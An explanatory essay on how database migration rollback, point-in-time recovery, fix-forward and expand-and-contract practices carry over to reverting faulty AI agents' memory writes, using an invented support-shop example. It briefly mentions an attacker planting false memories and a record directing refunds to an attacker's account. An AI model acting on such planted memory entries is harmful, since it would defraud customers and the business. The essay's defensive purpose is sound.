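# Database migration rollback as a precedent for reverting what AI agents write to memory

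## Database migrations, agent memory and the problem of undoing writes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes and facts kept from one conversation for use in later ones. Companies change their agents often, and when a new version turns out to be faulty, engineers can usually restore the old one within minutes. But the old version then reads from the same memory, which still contains whatever the faulty version wrote.

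Database engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. Restoring the old program doesn't undo the effects of a bad change to a live database, so they have developed practices for making such changes and backing out of them. How far those practices apply to agents depends on how similar agent memory is to a database.

### Schemas, migrations and canaries

A database keeps its data in tables. A shop might have a table of orders, with one row per order and columns for the customer, the date and the amount. The schema defines which tables exist, which columns they have, what type of value each column accepts and which rules the values must obey. If the schema requires every order to have a date, the database will reject an order without one, whichever program sends it.

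A migration is a scripted change to the schema, the data, or both. Suppose the shop wants to store a refund deadline with every order. The migration adds a column and calculates a deadline for each order already in the table. Engineers keep these scripts in order alongside the program's code, and a tool runs the ones that haven't yet been applied to a given copy of the database. Many tools also accept a second script, called a down migration, which is meant to reverse the first. If the first script deleted a column, the down migration can re-create the column but can't bring back the values that were in it.

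Programs change as well, and as a precaution engineers usually release a new version in stages. In the common form, which Danilo Sato describes in *Canary Release* (2014), they send a small share of users to the new version, increase that share as they gain confidence, and return those users to the old version if something breaks. The new version is called the canary version, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. The old version is called the stable version, and the decision to replace it with the canary is called promotion. Sato adds that database changes need separate attention because both versions of the program have to work with the same database for a while.

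A canary release is useful mostly because it reduces the number of requests a bad release can break. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a release that fails one request in five. If it gets all the traffic, 20% of requests fail. If it gets 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%. This calculation holds only for failures that end with the request. A wrong record stays in the store after the canary has gone, and if the stable version uses the same store, the damage is no longer confined to that 5% of traffic. The chapter does warn that the canary and the rest of the service may share data stores, which lets a bad canary harm the rest.

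AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, a page of advice for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, applies the same approach to agents. It recommends starting a new version on 5–10% of traffic, promoting it only when the quality metrics look clean, and being able to restore a known-good version in under five minutes. It sensibly notes that the known-good version may not be the previous one, which may have shipped only an hour earlier. The advice covers prompts, tool permissions, decision boundaries and the thresholds for passing a case to a person, but none of its seven steps deals with what the agent wrote to memory while the replaced version was running.

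### What an agent keeps between conversations

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software around it stores text and includes some of it in the model's later input. AWS's *Memory types*, the documentation for Amazon's agent memory service, divides this stored material into short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory is the raw history of customer questions and replies, saved as events under a session. Long-term memory is what a background process extracts from that history, such as facts, preferences and summaries. For example, if a customer mentions a favourite shoe brand, the agent can suggest it in a later conversation. The process also merges new extractions with existing records, so a single record may draw on several conversations. Because the process runs in the background, records from a canary's last conversations could still arrive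 after traffic has moved back to the previous version.

*Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes the mainstream design for agent memory. The software splits the dialogue into windows by turn, session or topic, and a language model with a fixed prompt writes down the key facts from each window. When a question comes in, the system fetches the stored entries most similar to it and gives them to the model along with the question. This search often uses a vector index, which holds a long list of numbers for each entry. Another model computes the numbers from the text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The index therefore holds a second trace of every record, and anyone who deletes a record from the store must also delete it from the index.

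Agent memory has very little schema. A database can reject a word where a number belongs, but a memory store that holds plain sentences will accept "refunds are open for 60 days" as readily as "refunds are open for 30 days", and the form of the sentences doesn't show which one is wrong. Later steps may not catch the error either. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, point out that extraction is usually a one-off step, and that without verification, errors and hallucinations may stay in memory for a long time.

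Agents store more than facts and summaries. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, also includes learned procedures that the agent replays and ledgers of unfinished tasks. It separates facts from preferences, treating a fact as evidence for the model to reason over and a preference as a standing instruction. If that's right, leaving a wrong preference in place is worse than leaving a wrong fact. Here, agent-written state means all of this and anything else an agent stores that later runs read, and a memory record is one stored item of that state.

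It also matters which agents read the store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files in a store that several agents can use at the same time, so a faulty agent's notes can reach agents that nobody has changed. An audit log shows which agent and session a memory came from, which is much more than many databases record about a row.

### Reverting code and reverting data

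A program's code is a set of files, and version-control software keeps every past version of them. Reverting a change means copying the old files over the new ones. The restored code is identical to what ran before, regardless of what has happened since.

Data can't be reverted by putting back an old file, because the writes from a faulty version of a program are mixed with everyone else's. Other programs read those writes, act on them and sometimes update them before anyone finds the fault. There may be an old backup, but it lacks all the good data that arrived after it.

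*You Can't Have a Rollback Button*, an essay on Dan McKinley's site, uses a short program to show that rolling back code doesn't undo what it wrote. Version 1 looks up a value in a cache (a fast temporary copy of the data), goes to the database only if the cache is empty, and prints 1. Version 2 has a bug that puts the letter x into the cache where a number belongs, and it crashes. The engineer rolls back to version 1, but that now crashes too because it reads the x. The fix is a third version that catches the error, fetches the correct value from the database and overwrites the bad one.

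That program's problem was easier to notice and fix than an agent's. The x caused a crash, so someone noticed, and the database still had a good copy. A memory record with a wrong refund period causes no crash, and often the only other record is the raw conversation, in which the faulty version of the agent may have told the customer the same wrong thing.

Rolling back can become impossible even when the new version has no bug. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by the Amazon engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri, describes a program whose new version starts compressing data before saving it to disk. Both versions work as intended, but once the new one has saved some compressed data, the old one can't read it.

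*Prompts Don't Roll Back Like Code* (Tian Pan, tianpan.co, 2026) describes the equivalent problem for agents. A team tries a new prompt on 10% of users, sees the helpfulness score for that group fall by four points, and reverts. The score stays down because the users' conversation histories still contain replies that the bad prompt produced. The software sends those replies back to the model on every turn, and the model tends to write similar ones. Pan names no company and gives no data, so this is only an illustration, but the mechanism follows from how multi-turn chat products work. It needs only the raw conversation history, not long-term memory.

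### Prompt, tools and memory

Pan takes the argument further in *The Rollback That Couldn't* (tianpan.co, July 2026), which divides an agent deployment into a prompt, a tool contract and a memory. The prompt is the set of written instructions and examples the model works from, and the tool contract lists the name, parameters and description of each tool the model can call. In Pan's account, prompts change daily, tools change weekly, and memory changes with every conversation. Different teams look after the prompt and the tools, and it's often unclear who looks after the memory. Any tests run before launch covered only the versions of the prompt, tools and memory in place at the time.

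Suppose the new prompt makes the agent invent refund amounts. The prompt team switches the system back to last week's prompt, which takes thirty seconds, and the agent gets worse. Last week's prompt refers to a tool called `lookup_order`, which the platform team has since renamed `orders.search`. The memory has also filled up with preference summaries in the new prompt's format, and under the old prompt the model mistakes them for instructions from the user. Pan calls the result a chimera. It combines last week's prompt with today's tools and memory, and nobody has ever tested that combination. It is also hard to debug, because the fault is in how the parts work together, and each team checks only its own part and finds nothing wrong.

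Reverting the memory alone runs into the same difficulty from the other side. In tianpan.co's *Point-in-Time Restore for Systems That Learn* (2026), an attacker plants false memories on Tuesday and the team restores Monday's backup on Thursday. The restored memories mention a tool that got a new name on Wednesday. The prompt, too, dates from Wednesday, when someone adjusted it to counteract the false memories, and it now counteracts something that isn't there. (Pan counts five parts in this essay, with the vector index and the model itself as the extra two. The number matters less than the fact that they move separately.)

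These incidents are constructed, and Pan offers no figures on how often real ones occur. But the parts do depend on each other, and at least one platform has a rule to account for this. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, lets customers return to an earlier version of an agent only if that version's knowledge bases, agent routes, function routes and guardrails remain available. A customer who has deleted a knowledge base, which is a collection of material the agent searches, can't go back to a version that used it. Before the switch, the control panel shows the settings of both versions for comparison. The rule prevents the crudest sort of chimera, an old agent that relies on something no longer there. However, it only requires that these parts still exist, so a knowledge base that now contains something false would satisfy it.

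One answer is to version the parts together. Amazon's agent platform does this for settings. According to AWS's *Harness versioning*, each update creates a complete, unchangeable version that covers the model, prompt, tools, memory, limits and environment. That deals with the renamed tool in Pan's story, at least where the version includes the tool's definition. But it freezes only the memory's configuration, not its contents.

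Some tools can revert the contents of memory, but they vary a lot in how much they cover. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes a feature that undoes a chosen request and every later one within a session, but does not revert user-level or app-level state. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a service that saves a new revision whenever a memory changes and can return that individual memory to an earlier revision. This is useful for correcting a single bad fact, but after a faulty release, someone would first have to find out which memories to revert.

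*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) takes a snapshot of an agent's entire long-term memory at every write and can restore any snapshot. Pan's claim that memory is the part that "can't roll back" is therefore too strong. A team can restore an earlier version of the memory if it kept one and is willing to lose the good records written since. Such tools are still rare. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of their 435 works, and that count includes restoring a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished task and reversing an effect on the outside world.

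Some writing on agents has begun to use database vocabulary. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that rollback must be a tested recovery procedure, not just an instruction to restore the prior prompt. If an update changed persistent memory, recovery may require a snapshot or a reversible migration. Lonkar proposes the framework without testing it on a real agent, and doesn't explain what a reversible migration of an agent's notes would look like.

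### An invented example

In this invented example, a shop's support agent handles 20,000 conversations a day and writes three memory records in each, or 60,000 records a day. The shop tests a canary version on 5% of the traffic for two days. During those two days, the faulty window, the canary version writes 6,000 records and the stable version writes 114,000.

One in ten of the canary's records, 600 in all, gives a wrong refund period, such as 60 days when the shop allows 30. If each version has its own store, all 600 are in the canary's store. If the two versions share a store, the stable version also reads the faulty records and writes 200 more records based on them.

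## Reversing a migration, restoring a backup or fixing forward

The shop in the example has 800 faulty memory records among the 120,000 that its agent wrote in two days. An engineer with a similar problem in a live database can run a down migration, restore a backup, or fix forward, which means repairing the damage with a further change instead of returning to an earlier state. The right choice depends mostly on what people have written since the bad change and whether anyone can tell good writes from bad ones.

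### What a down migration deletes

Suppose the shop adds a column for delivery notes to its orders table on Monday, and customers start filling it in. On Tuesday evening the new checkout page turns out to have a bug. An engineer puts the old page back and runs the down migration, which removes the column. On Wednesday, with the bug fixed, the engineer runs the original migration again.

| Order | Note on Monday | Note on Tuesday | Note on Wednesday |
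|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | (empty) | Leave with neighbour | (empty) |
| 502 | (empty) | Ring twice | (empty) |
| 503 | (no order yet) | Gate code 4417 | (empty) |

Both scripts worked as intended, and Wednesday's schema is identical to Monday's, but the notes are gone. Besides deleting data that the shop wants, a down migration can keep data that it doesn't want. Prisma's *Generating down migrations*, a guide to an earlier version of a database toolkit, explains that if a script changed data during the original migration, the down migration reverts the schema but leaves the changed data as it is.

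Other changes have no inverse at all. Suppose a migration merges the columns for first name and last name into one, and call the merge *f*. Then two different customers can end up with the same value:

*f*(Ana Maria, Lopez) = Ana Maria Lopez

*f*(Ana, Maria Lopez) = Ana Maria Lopez

A down migration would need a function *g* that turns each merged name back into the pair it came from. But both customers have the same merged name, and *g* can return only one pair for it, so *g* is wrong for at least one of them. No many-to-one function, meaning one that gives the same output for different inputs, has an inverse. As Rickard writes in *Pitfalls of Database Migrations*, "Not all transformations have an inverse".

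An engineer can get round this by saving the original columns before the merge, so that the down migration can look up the old values. Redgate's *Rollback guidance* warns that on a very large table this copying could make a deployment take hours. The copy also goes out of date. If Ana changes her surname after the merge, the saved columns still have the old one, and the down migration will restore it. Van der Herten's *Why I don't use down migrations* describes the same problem with splitting a name field in two, which arises once users have edited the two halves.

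The script may also run against a database in a state its author didn't plan for. Atlas, a migration software company, gives the example of a migration that should add two columns but fails after the first. The down migration then tries to remove both and fails too. Some databases, such as PostgreSQL, can prevent this by running most schema changes inside a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. MySQL can't do this. If a migration fails halfway without a transaction, the only two options according to SQLServerCentral are to undo the finished steps with a hand-written script or restore a backup from before the update.

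When an automated deployment system rolls a program back, it fetches the package for the previous version. According to Atlas, that package doesn't contain the down migration, because the down migration came with the later version.

### Teams that never go back

Some experienced developers have given up on down migrations. Taylor Otwell, who created the Laravel web framework, said on a podcast that his view had become "you just never rollback. Ever." According to Laravel Daily, he could never guarantee that rolling back his own products wouldn't lose customer data, so he would write a new migration to fix the problem. Van der Herten's company, Spatie, has also used forward-only migrations for years. He suspects that down migrations are the least tested code in most Laravel applications, because developers write them once and forget them.

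The Atlas essay reports that its author worked on projects with thousands of down migrations and never ran one on a live system. The company also interviewed engineers from many industries and found only one team that routinely ran them in production, and that team wasn't happy with the results. The interviewees were potential customers, not a survey sample, so the interviews don't establish how rare the practice is, but the argument about lost data doesn't depend on its rarity.

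Redgate's *How to Avoid Rollbacks in Database DevOps* recommends small, backwards-compatible changes and fixing forward, but accepts that some teams need rollback scripts. Regulated companies may have internal procedures that require them. If every second of downtime is very expensive, a team won't want to wait for someone to write and test a fix. Redgate calls the scripts "training wheels" for teams that are still learning to release small changes often. It suggests counting how many times anyone uses one in production, which seems a fair test, though probably few teams do it.

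Otwell allowed that rolling back is probably fine if traffic is low and the developer is fairly sure that nobody has touched the new schema. The Atlas team at first refused to support down migrations, but later built a check for roughly this condition into the tool's `migrate down` command. The command inspects the current database, including any half-finished migration, and works out the steps back from there instead of running a prewritten script. It checks whether a table or column is empty before removing it. On PostgreSQL, it runs the whole plan in one transaction. On MySQL, it reverses one statement at a time and records each success, so an engineer can rerun the command after a failure and continue from the same point.

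Prisma no longer treats down migrations as a separate type of migration. According to Prisma's *Rollbacks and recovery*, an engineer undoes a change by planning another migration from the current state to the earlier one, and can edit it before running it. If the plan removes a column, the tool prints a warning, and the engineer can add a step that copies the column's contents somewhere safe. The engineer is responsible for adding that step, because the command that applies the migration runs destructive steps without asking again.

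A down migration is safe if the database is in the state that the script was written for, nobody has stored anything of value in the new structure, and the change either has a true inverse or saved a copy of the data it changed. These conditions often hold on a test system or a few minutes after a release, but they soon stop holding on a busy live system.

### Why an agent's notes have no down migration

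The author of a migration knows beforehand which tables and columns it will change, but no one scripts an agent's writes in advance. The canary version wrote its 6,000 records from 2,000 conversations with customers, and no one could have prepared a script that listed them. At most, the shop can prepare a query such as "every record that the canary version wrote". This works only if the memory store keeps the version with each record, and even then it misses the 200 records that the stable version wrote.

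Agent memory also has the problem of the missing inverse. Memory software constantly merges records, and merging sentences is even harder to reverse than merging columns. Suppose the memory about a customer contains "wants receipts by email" and "wants a phone call about delays", and the canary version merges these into "prefers email". Nobody can recover the preference for phone calls about delays from the merged sentence.

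Google Cloud's memory service keeps the inputs when it merges new information into a memory, much as a careful database engineer would. The new revision contains both the merged text and the newly extracted text from before the merge, and the previous revision still has the old wording. Lonkar doesn't define "reversible migration" for an agent's notes, but the most sensible reading may be that a migration is reversible if the old notes still exist somewhere.

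### Restoring to a chosen moment

If a database is backed up at midnight and something goes wrong at noon, restoring the backup loses twelve hours of work. Point-in-time recovery reduces this loss using a log. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-In-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains that the database records every change to its data files in a write-ahead log. The log is mainly for repairing the database after a crash, but an engineer who keeps the old log files can also replay them onto a backup.

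interdb.jp's *How Point-in-Time Recovery Works* goes through an example in which someone makes a mistake at 12:05 on 1 January 2024. The engineer removes the damaged database, puts back a backup from before that time, and sets 12:05 as the recovery target. PostgreSQL then replays the log from the backup up to the target and stops. According to Pigsty's *How PITR Works*, any transaction still unfinished at that moment disappears completely, so the result never contains half a transaction.

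The restored database is missing every change made after 12:05, good or bad. Switching to a new copy of the database and keeping the old one on standby doesn't prevent this loss by itself because, as Redgate points out, the old copy lacks everything users have written since the switch.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a restore that lost about six hours of data. An engineer had deleted about 300 GB from the main database, thinking it was the secondary one. There were no regular backups because a version mismatch had made the backup program fail, and the mail system had rejected its error messages. The best remaining copy was a snapshot that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier for a test system. GitLab restored it after about 18 hours of downtime and lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

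Even this restore needed some repairs. The test copy had no webhooks (automatic messages to other companies' systems), so engineers recovered them from a separate copy of the snapshot. They also raised the counters for new record numbers by 100,000 so that the database would not reuse the numbers of lost records, which links elsewhere might still refer to. An agent's memory has similar links. For example, a ticket in the shop's order system might quote the number of a memory record that a restore has removed.

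### GitHub in October 2018

In October 2018, GitHub had to choose between recovering quickly and keeping all its data. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* explains in unusual detail how the engineers decided. GitHub kept copies of its databases on groups of servers. In each group, one server, the primary, accepted writes, and the others copied them. The primaries were on the US East Coast, close to the programs that used them.

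At 22:52 UTC on 21 October, maintenance work cut the connection between GitHub's East Coast network hub and its main data centre there for 43 seconds. During the cut, the software that manages the primaries moved the primary role to servers on the West Coast. When the connection returned, GitHub's programs began to send new writes to the West. But the East Coast servers had a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West, so each coast now had data that the other lacked.

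GitHub could have recovered quickly by making the East Coast servers primary again. But by the time the engineers considered this, the West Coast servers had accepted writes for nearly 40 minutes, and going back would have discarded them. GitHub decided to keep them, and described this as "failing-forward". As a result, programs on the East Coast had to send every write across the country, which made the site unusable for many people. The engineers also stopped delivering webhooks and building the websites that GitHub hosts, to avoid endangering data that users had already sent.

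GitHub's engineers then restored the East Coast servers from backups and had them copy the newer data from the West. GitHub made backups every four hours, but they ran to terabytes and took hours to fetch and load. The East Coast primaries were back at 11:12 the next day. The remaining copies caught up at 16:24, later than the engineers had predicted, because users in Europe and America had started their day and were writing new data. GitHub finished processing a backlog of more than five million webhook events and 80,000 website builds at 23:03. The service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

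Few writes were stranded on the East Coast, with 954 in one of the busiest groups of servers. Engineers extracted them from the logs and separated those that software could merge from those they had to ask the user about. In some cases the user had already repeated the action.

GitLab restored its snapshot without adding later writes, while GitHub restored an old backup and then added every later write to it. GitHub could do this because all the later writes were good, and the only difficulty was combining them. For the shop, replaying everything after the snapshot would also bring back the 800 faulty records. A team can keep copying new writes to the old structure so that it can revert without losing them, but this doesn't separate good writes from bad ones either.

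### The price of a snapshot for the shop

Suppose the shop took a snapshot of its shared memory store just before it started the canary version, and now restores that snapshot. The restore removes all 800 bad records, but also the 119,200 good ones from the same two days, or 149 good records for every bad one.

A later recovery target doesn't help much. The canary version wrote wrong refund periods throughout the two days, so restoring to the end of the first day would keep about half of both the good and the bad records. A database engineer can pick 12:05 because someone ran one bad command then, but a faulty agent version can write bad records for as long as it runs.

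Sending fewer customers to the canary version limits the harm it does, but in a shared store it also makes restoring a snapshot harder to justify. If the shop had sent 2.5% of its traffic to the canary version and the number of bad records had scaled in proportion, there would have been 400 bad records, and the restore would still have removed all 120,000.

Counting records doesn't measure harm. Removing a single record that tells the agent to send refunds to an attacker's account might be worth losing thousands of shoe preferences. The shop may also still have the raw conversations and be able to rebuild its notes from them. But whether the agent works at all depends partly on its good memories. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs on 150 failed agent runs. Erasing the whole memory fixed 40.7% of them, while a targeted repair that kept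 every good memory fixed 85.3%. The targeted repair achieved this only because the researchers had told it which records were faulty.

### Correcting without erasing

Accountants have long fixed mistakes forward, correcting a ledger only by adding new entries and never by erasing old ones. A bookkeeper who enters a payment of 500 as 5,000 corrects the total by adding an entry for minus 4,500. The full history remains available to anyone who wants to find out what went wrong. Pat Helland uses this practice as a model for computing in an article in ACM Queue.

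Correcting an error with a new entry works in a ledger because the reader adds up the entries, so the correction cancels the error. A language model doesn't add up its memory records. If the store contains "refunds are open for 60 days" and a later "correction: refunds are open for 30 days", a search may find both, and the model has to choose between them, or it may find only the wrong one.

A correction needs a rule that hides the record it corrects. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a rule on a benchmark of conflicting facts, in which the latest statement counts as correct. In one case, an earlier memory gives the film director Cédric Klapisch's country of citizenship as France, and a later one gives it as Malaysia. An ordinary similarity search showed both records to the model, which answered France and scored zero. The paper's memory software, also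 called MemTxn, detects the conflict and shows the model only the later record. This raised scores by 17 to 24 points out of 100 in five representative tests with different models. The gain was smallest with GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five.

The example also shows the danger of letting the newest record win. Klapisch is French, so the benchmark rewards a false answer. Cui and colleagues say that their rule establishes which version is visible, not which is true. In the shop, the canary version's "60 days" is newer than the stable version's "30 days", so the rule would favour the error until someone added a correction. Even then, conclusions the agent had drawn from the wrong record could remain in the store.

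Fixing forward also requires someone to find the bad records, which is its main difficulty. In a database, an engineer can often describe the damage with a query, for example all orders with a negative price. Redgate adds that finding the damage is easier if each release contains only a few changes, because fewer things could have gone wrong. The shop's engineers can search the agent's memory for "60 days", but the agent may have written "two months" or "plenty of time left", and some records that mention 60 days will be about something else, such as a warranty.

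Google's memory service lets developers attach any label to a revision and then list only the revisions with that label. The documentation suggests labelling the source of the data, but labelling the agent's version would work just as well. The shop could then examine 6,000 records instead of 120,000, though it would still need another way to find the 200 records from the stable version.

After that, the shop could return the changed memories to their previous revisions, one at a time. When the service changes or deletes a memory, its response includes a reference to the previous revision, which a team could save. A memory that the canary version created has no earlier revision, so the shop would have to delete or rewrite it. Revisions expire after 365 days by default, and developers can change that period or switch revisions off.

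The limit is tighter for deleted memories, because the service keeps their old revisions for only up to 48 hours. It can delete a memory automatically if new information seems to invalidate it, so a wrong "60 days" might well cause it to delete a correct "30 days". The shop ran its canary version for two days, so by the time it stopped, the correct records that the canary had deleted on the first morning would be at or past the limit.

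### Restoring compared with telling the agent to forget

Instead of repairing the memory store, the team could tell the agent to ignore everything it learned after Monday. This seems easier, since the agent follows instructions in plain language, and no database offers anything like it. Su and colleagues compared this approach with a real restore using their ChronoMem system.

For each write, ChronoMem logs the event, takes a snapshot of the user's whole memory, attaches a short description of what changed, and moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version, all in one transaction. To restore a snapshot, it replaces the current memory with that snapshot, moves HEAD back to that version and deletes the versions after it, again in one transaction. It then updates the search index in a separate step, which the paper describes only as "best-effort". If the index is in another system, searches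 might keep returning records that the store no longer has.

The researchers adapted two existing benchmarks, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench, which test whether agents remember long conversations. They first gave the agent the entire conversation, including everything after the target version. Then they asked it in plain language to go back, for example to the time when a certain fact was still true. Finally, they asked questions whose correct answers were the ones from that earlier time, so an agent that used later information would lose marks.

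They compared ChronoMem with three methods that don't restore the memory. The prompt-only method left the memory unchanged and only added an instruction to go back. The full-history method put the whole conversation into the model's input, with an instruction to answer as if the later part hadn't happened. The retrieval-only method gave the model the old memory items most similar to the question. The scores are percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, in that order.

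| Method | LoCoMo (overlap with the correct answer) | MemoryAgentBench (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 2.3 / 2.8 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 1.2 / 0.0 |
| Full-history | 19.3 / 20.6 / 13.5 | 21.3 / 24.7 / 14.9 |
| Retrieval-only | 28.9 / 27.1 / 19.4 | 35.5 / 34.2 / 31.0 |
| ChronoMem | 36.1 / 38.5 / 31.3 | 53.8 / 55.1 / 44.6 |

Restoring the memory beat the best alternative by 7 to 12 points on LoCoMo and by 14 to 21 on MemoryAgentBench. It also came first on summaries of the earlier period, though by smaller margins. Telling the agent to forget hardly worked.

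The three models have only seven or eight billion parameters and are much weaker than those companies now use for serious agent work. A stronger model would probably follow the instruction better, so the near-zero scores shouldn't be generalized. Still, Cui and colleagues found that even GPT-5.4 did much worse when it could see an outdated record next to the current one. Removing the outdated record from view seems safer than relying on the model to ignore it.

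ChronoMem was much worse at working out which version the user meant. It compares the request with the description of each change, by keywords and by similarity of meaning, and has another model rank the best candidates. On LoCoMo, its first choice was correct in 20.5% of cases, and the right version was among its top five in 38.9%. For MemoryAgentBench, the corresponding figures are 33.4% and 60.2% in the paper's results table but 39.4% and 65.2% in its text. The first choice was usually wrong on both benchmarks, though on MemoryAgentBench it was within two versions of the right one in 58% of cases. The agent answered questions from the version ChronoMem selected, so its answer scores presumably reflect these mistakes.

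This weakness matters less for a faulty release, because ChronoMem also accepts an exact version number. The shop can supply it because it knows when it started the canary version. The weakness would matter if the shop let customers say "forget what I told you about my move" and acted on the result.

Choosing the wrong version matters more because ChronoMem keeps a single line of history and cuts off everything after the restored version. A person who notices the mistake can't simply go forward again. The log of events may still contain the raw writes, but the snapshots are gone. According to Pigsty, a restored PostgreSQL database starts a new timeline whose log files don't overwrite the old ones, so an engineer who picked the wrong target can try another. Prisma also keeps the history of schema changes. In the words of an earlier version of its *Rollbacks and recovery*, "history only ever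 grows", and its record shows both the original migration and the one that undid it. Su and colleagues acknowledge ChronoMem's limitation and name branching histories as future work, but keeping the later versions seems more urgent than that for a system so poor at choosing the right one.

ChronoMem keeps a separate history for each user of an application, which could help the shop a great deal. If its memory worked this way, the shop could restore only the records of customers who had talked to the canary version, at most 2,000 people, and leave everyone else's alone. It would lose the canary's 5,400 good records and whatever the stable version had recorded about those customers in the meantime, a far smaller loss than 119,200 records. This approach wouldn't work for notes that the agent shares between customers.

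### When a restored store is still wrong

A restore can also fail less visibly, because a single change to an agent's memory often touches several places in the store. In MemTxn, for instance, a change involves the new version of the fact, a pointer that marks it as current, and an entry in an event log. Cui and colleagues warn that repairing the storage does not necessarily restore the state the application should have. They describe a fault after which the pointer for the shop's return policy refers to version 3, but the row for version 3 is missing. An engineer who resets only one item may leave a mixture of old and new state that survives a restart.

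MemTxn saves the complete list of current versions before each protected update. After a fault, it restores that list, marks the displaced versions as rolled back and records the repair in the log, without having to identify which items the faulty update touched. The agent gets the old state back, as it would from a restore, but the history stays complete, as in an accountant's ledger where errors are corrected without erasing earlier entries.

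The researchers tested MemTxn on 68 conversation histories with four kinds of deliberate damage. In the hardest setting, where the fault affected 16 of 64 current facts, MemTxn restored the right state in all 272 runs. A simpler method that undid only one item failed in all 136 runs where the fault left a half-finished update or a log that did not match the data.

These results apply only when something outside MemTxn detects the fault and the saved list is intact. Cui and colleagues do not guarantee that MemTxn handles concurrent updates or repeated faults. The shop also has a different kind of problem, because its store is consistent, with every pointer in place, and the wrong refund periods are valid records. MemTxn could restore the list from before the canary version, but doing so would hide the same 119,200 good records as any other snapshot would.

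The best state to return to may be one that never existed, because some information recorded since the earlier state should be kept. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a paper on agents that back out of mistakes during long tasks, treats where to resume and what information should survive as separate decisions. If an agent returns to an earlier step and also forgets why the last attempt failed, it may well fail in the same way again. The shop also has to decide what should survive a restore. Suppose that during the two days a customer asked the agent to delete a home address, and it did. The snapshot from before the canary version still contains the address, so a full restore would bring it back. The shop would need to list such deletions before restoring and reapply them afterwards.

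## Expand-and-contract changes and memory that two agent versions can read

Down migrations, restores and forward fixes all begin after a change has gone wrong, and they are hard partly because the change has replaced something the old program needs. Expand-and-contract avoids this: engineers add the new structure beside the old one, move the program to it in stages, and delete the old structure only when nothing uses it. Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* credits the idea to Joshua Kerievsky, who explained it in a 2010 talk as a safe way to restructure program code.

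### Splitting a name column in six steps

Suppose the shop stores each customer's full name in one column, `name`, and wants separate columns for first and last names. O'Reilly's *Rolling upgrades* uses the same split as its example of an incompatible change. The old program fails if `name` disappears, and the new one fails until `first_name` and `last_name` exist. The shop could close for an hour, convert everything and reopen. Hodgson (2023), in *Expand/Contract*, suggests considering this when possible, because the alternative takes several releases. Often it isn't, for example when customers update the program on their phones when they like.

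Barnett's *Backward compatible database changes* divides the gradual route into six steps. In the table, version 1 is the shop's original program, and versions 2, 3 and 4 are the releases the change requires.

| Step | Program reads | Program writes | What version 1 could still read | Does going back to version 1 lose data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add two empty columns | `name` | `name` | Every name | No |
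| 2. Release version 2, which writes to old and new columns | `name` | All three columns | Every name | No |
| 3. Backfill the new columns for existing customers | `name` | All three columns | Every name | No |
| 4. Release version 3, which reads the new columns | `first_name`, `last_name` | All three columns | Every name | No |
| 5. Release version 4, which stops writing to `name` | `first_name`, `last_name` | `first_name`, `last_name` | Only names saved before this step, some now out of date | Not if an engineer first copies the newer names back |
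| 6. Delete `name` | `first_name`, `last_name` | `first_name`, `last_name` | Nothing | Yes, anything that only `name` contained |

The new columns have to accept empty values at first, because version 1 doesn't fill them in and would otherwise fail whenever it added a customer. The double writing has to start before the backfill. Prisma's *Expand-and-contract migrations* describes what goes wrong otherwise, in a blog that replaces a published/unpublished flag with a status column. If the old code publishes a post after the backfill, it sets only the flag, and the post's status stays at "Draft". Prisma's remedy is to pause all writes until the new code is live.

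Prisma's backfill also includes a query that finds any unconverted rows. The tool runs this query before the backfill to check whether any rows need converting, and again afterwards to confirm that none remain. Such a query is easy to write for a column of names or flags.

The pattern allows a rollback without data loss up to step 4. Barnett says this is true at any step, but step 5 needs more care. If Ana Lopez changes her name to Ana Ruiz after step 5, the `name` column still contains Ana Lopez, and after a rollback version 1 would print the old surname on her parcels. An engineer can copy the correct name back from the new columns, but that takes time during an incident.

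Step 6 cannot be undone. If the backfill dropped titles such as "Dr", the old column had the only copy. Barnett waits a few days before deleting anything, and suggests renaming the old structure first if another team might still use it. A forgotten program that uses the old name then fails with an error, but the data is still there.

Some teams never reach step 6. Hodgson has seen several struggle to finish because they get the benefit of the new structure earlier and don't make time for the cleanup. Farries (2024), in *Schema changes and the power of expand-contract with pgroll*, describes the bloated, messy schemas that result when teams only ever add. Hodgson says a practiced team can complete all the steps in an hour or two if it can release at will, or in a month or two if it releases every two weeks.

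### What neighbouring versions owe each other

Engineers usually update servers one at a time during a release, so two versions of a program run side by side. GitLab's *Compatibility with multiple versions of the application running at the same time* therefore requires the program to work partway through the release too, such as when old code runs on a database that has already changed. Servers on different versions may also share work. In GitLab's example, an updated web server queues a job that a server with the old code then runs.

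Adjacent versions must always both work with the current data, including whatever the other one is writing. In the name example, each version has to write every column that its neighbour reads. Version 2 writes all three columns, so it can run beside both version 1, which reads `name`, and version 3, which reads the new columns. But version 3 can't run beside version 1, because it would miss every customer that version 1 added, so the shop has to finish each release before it starts the next.

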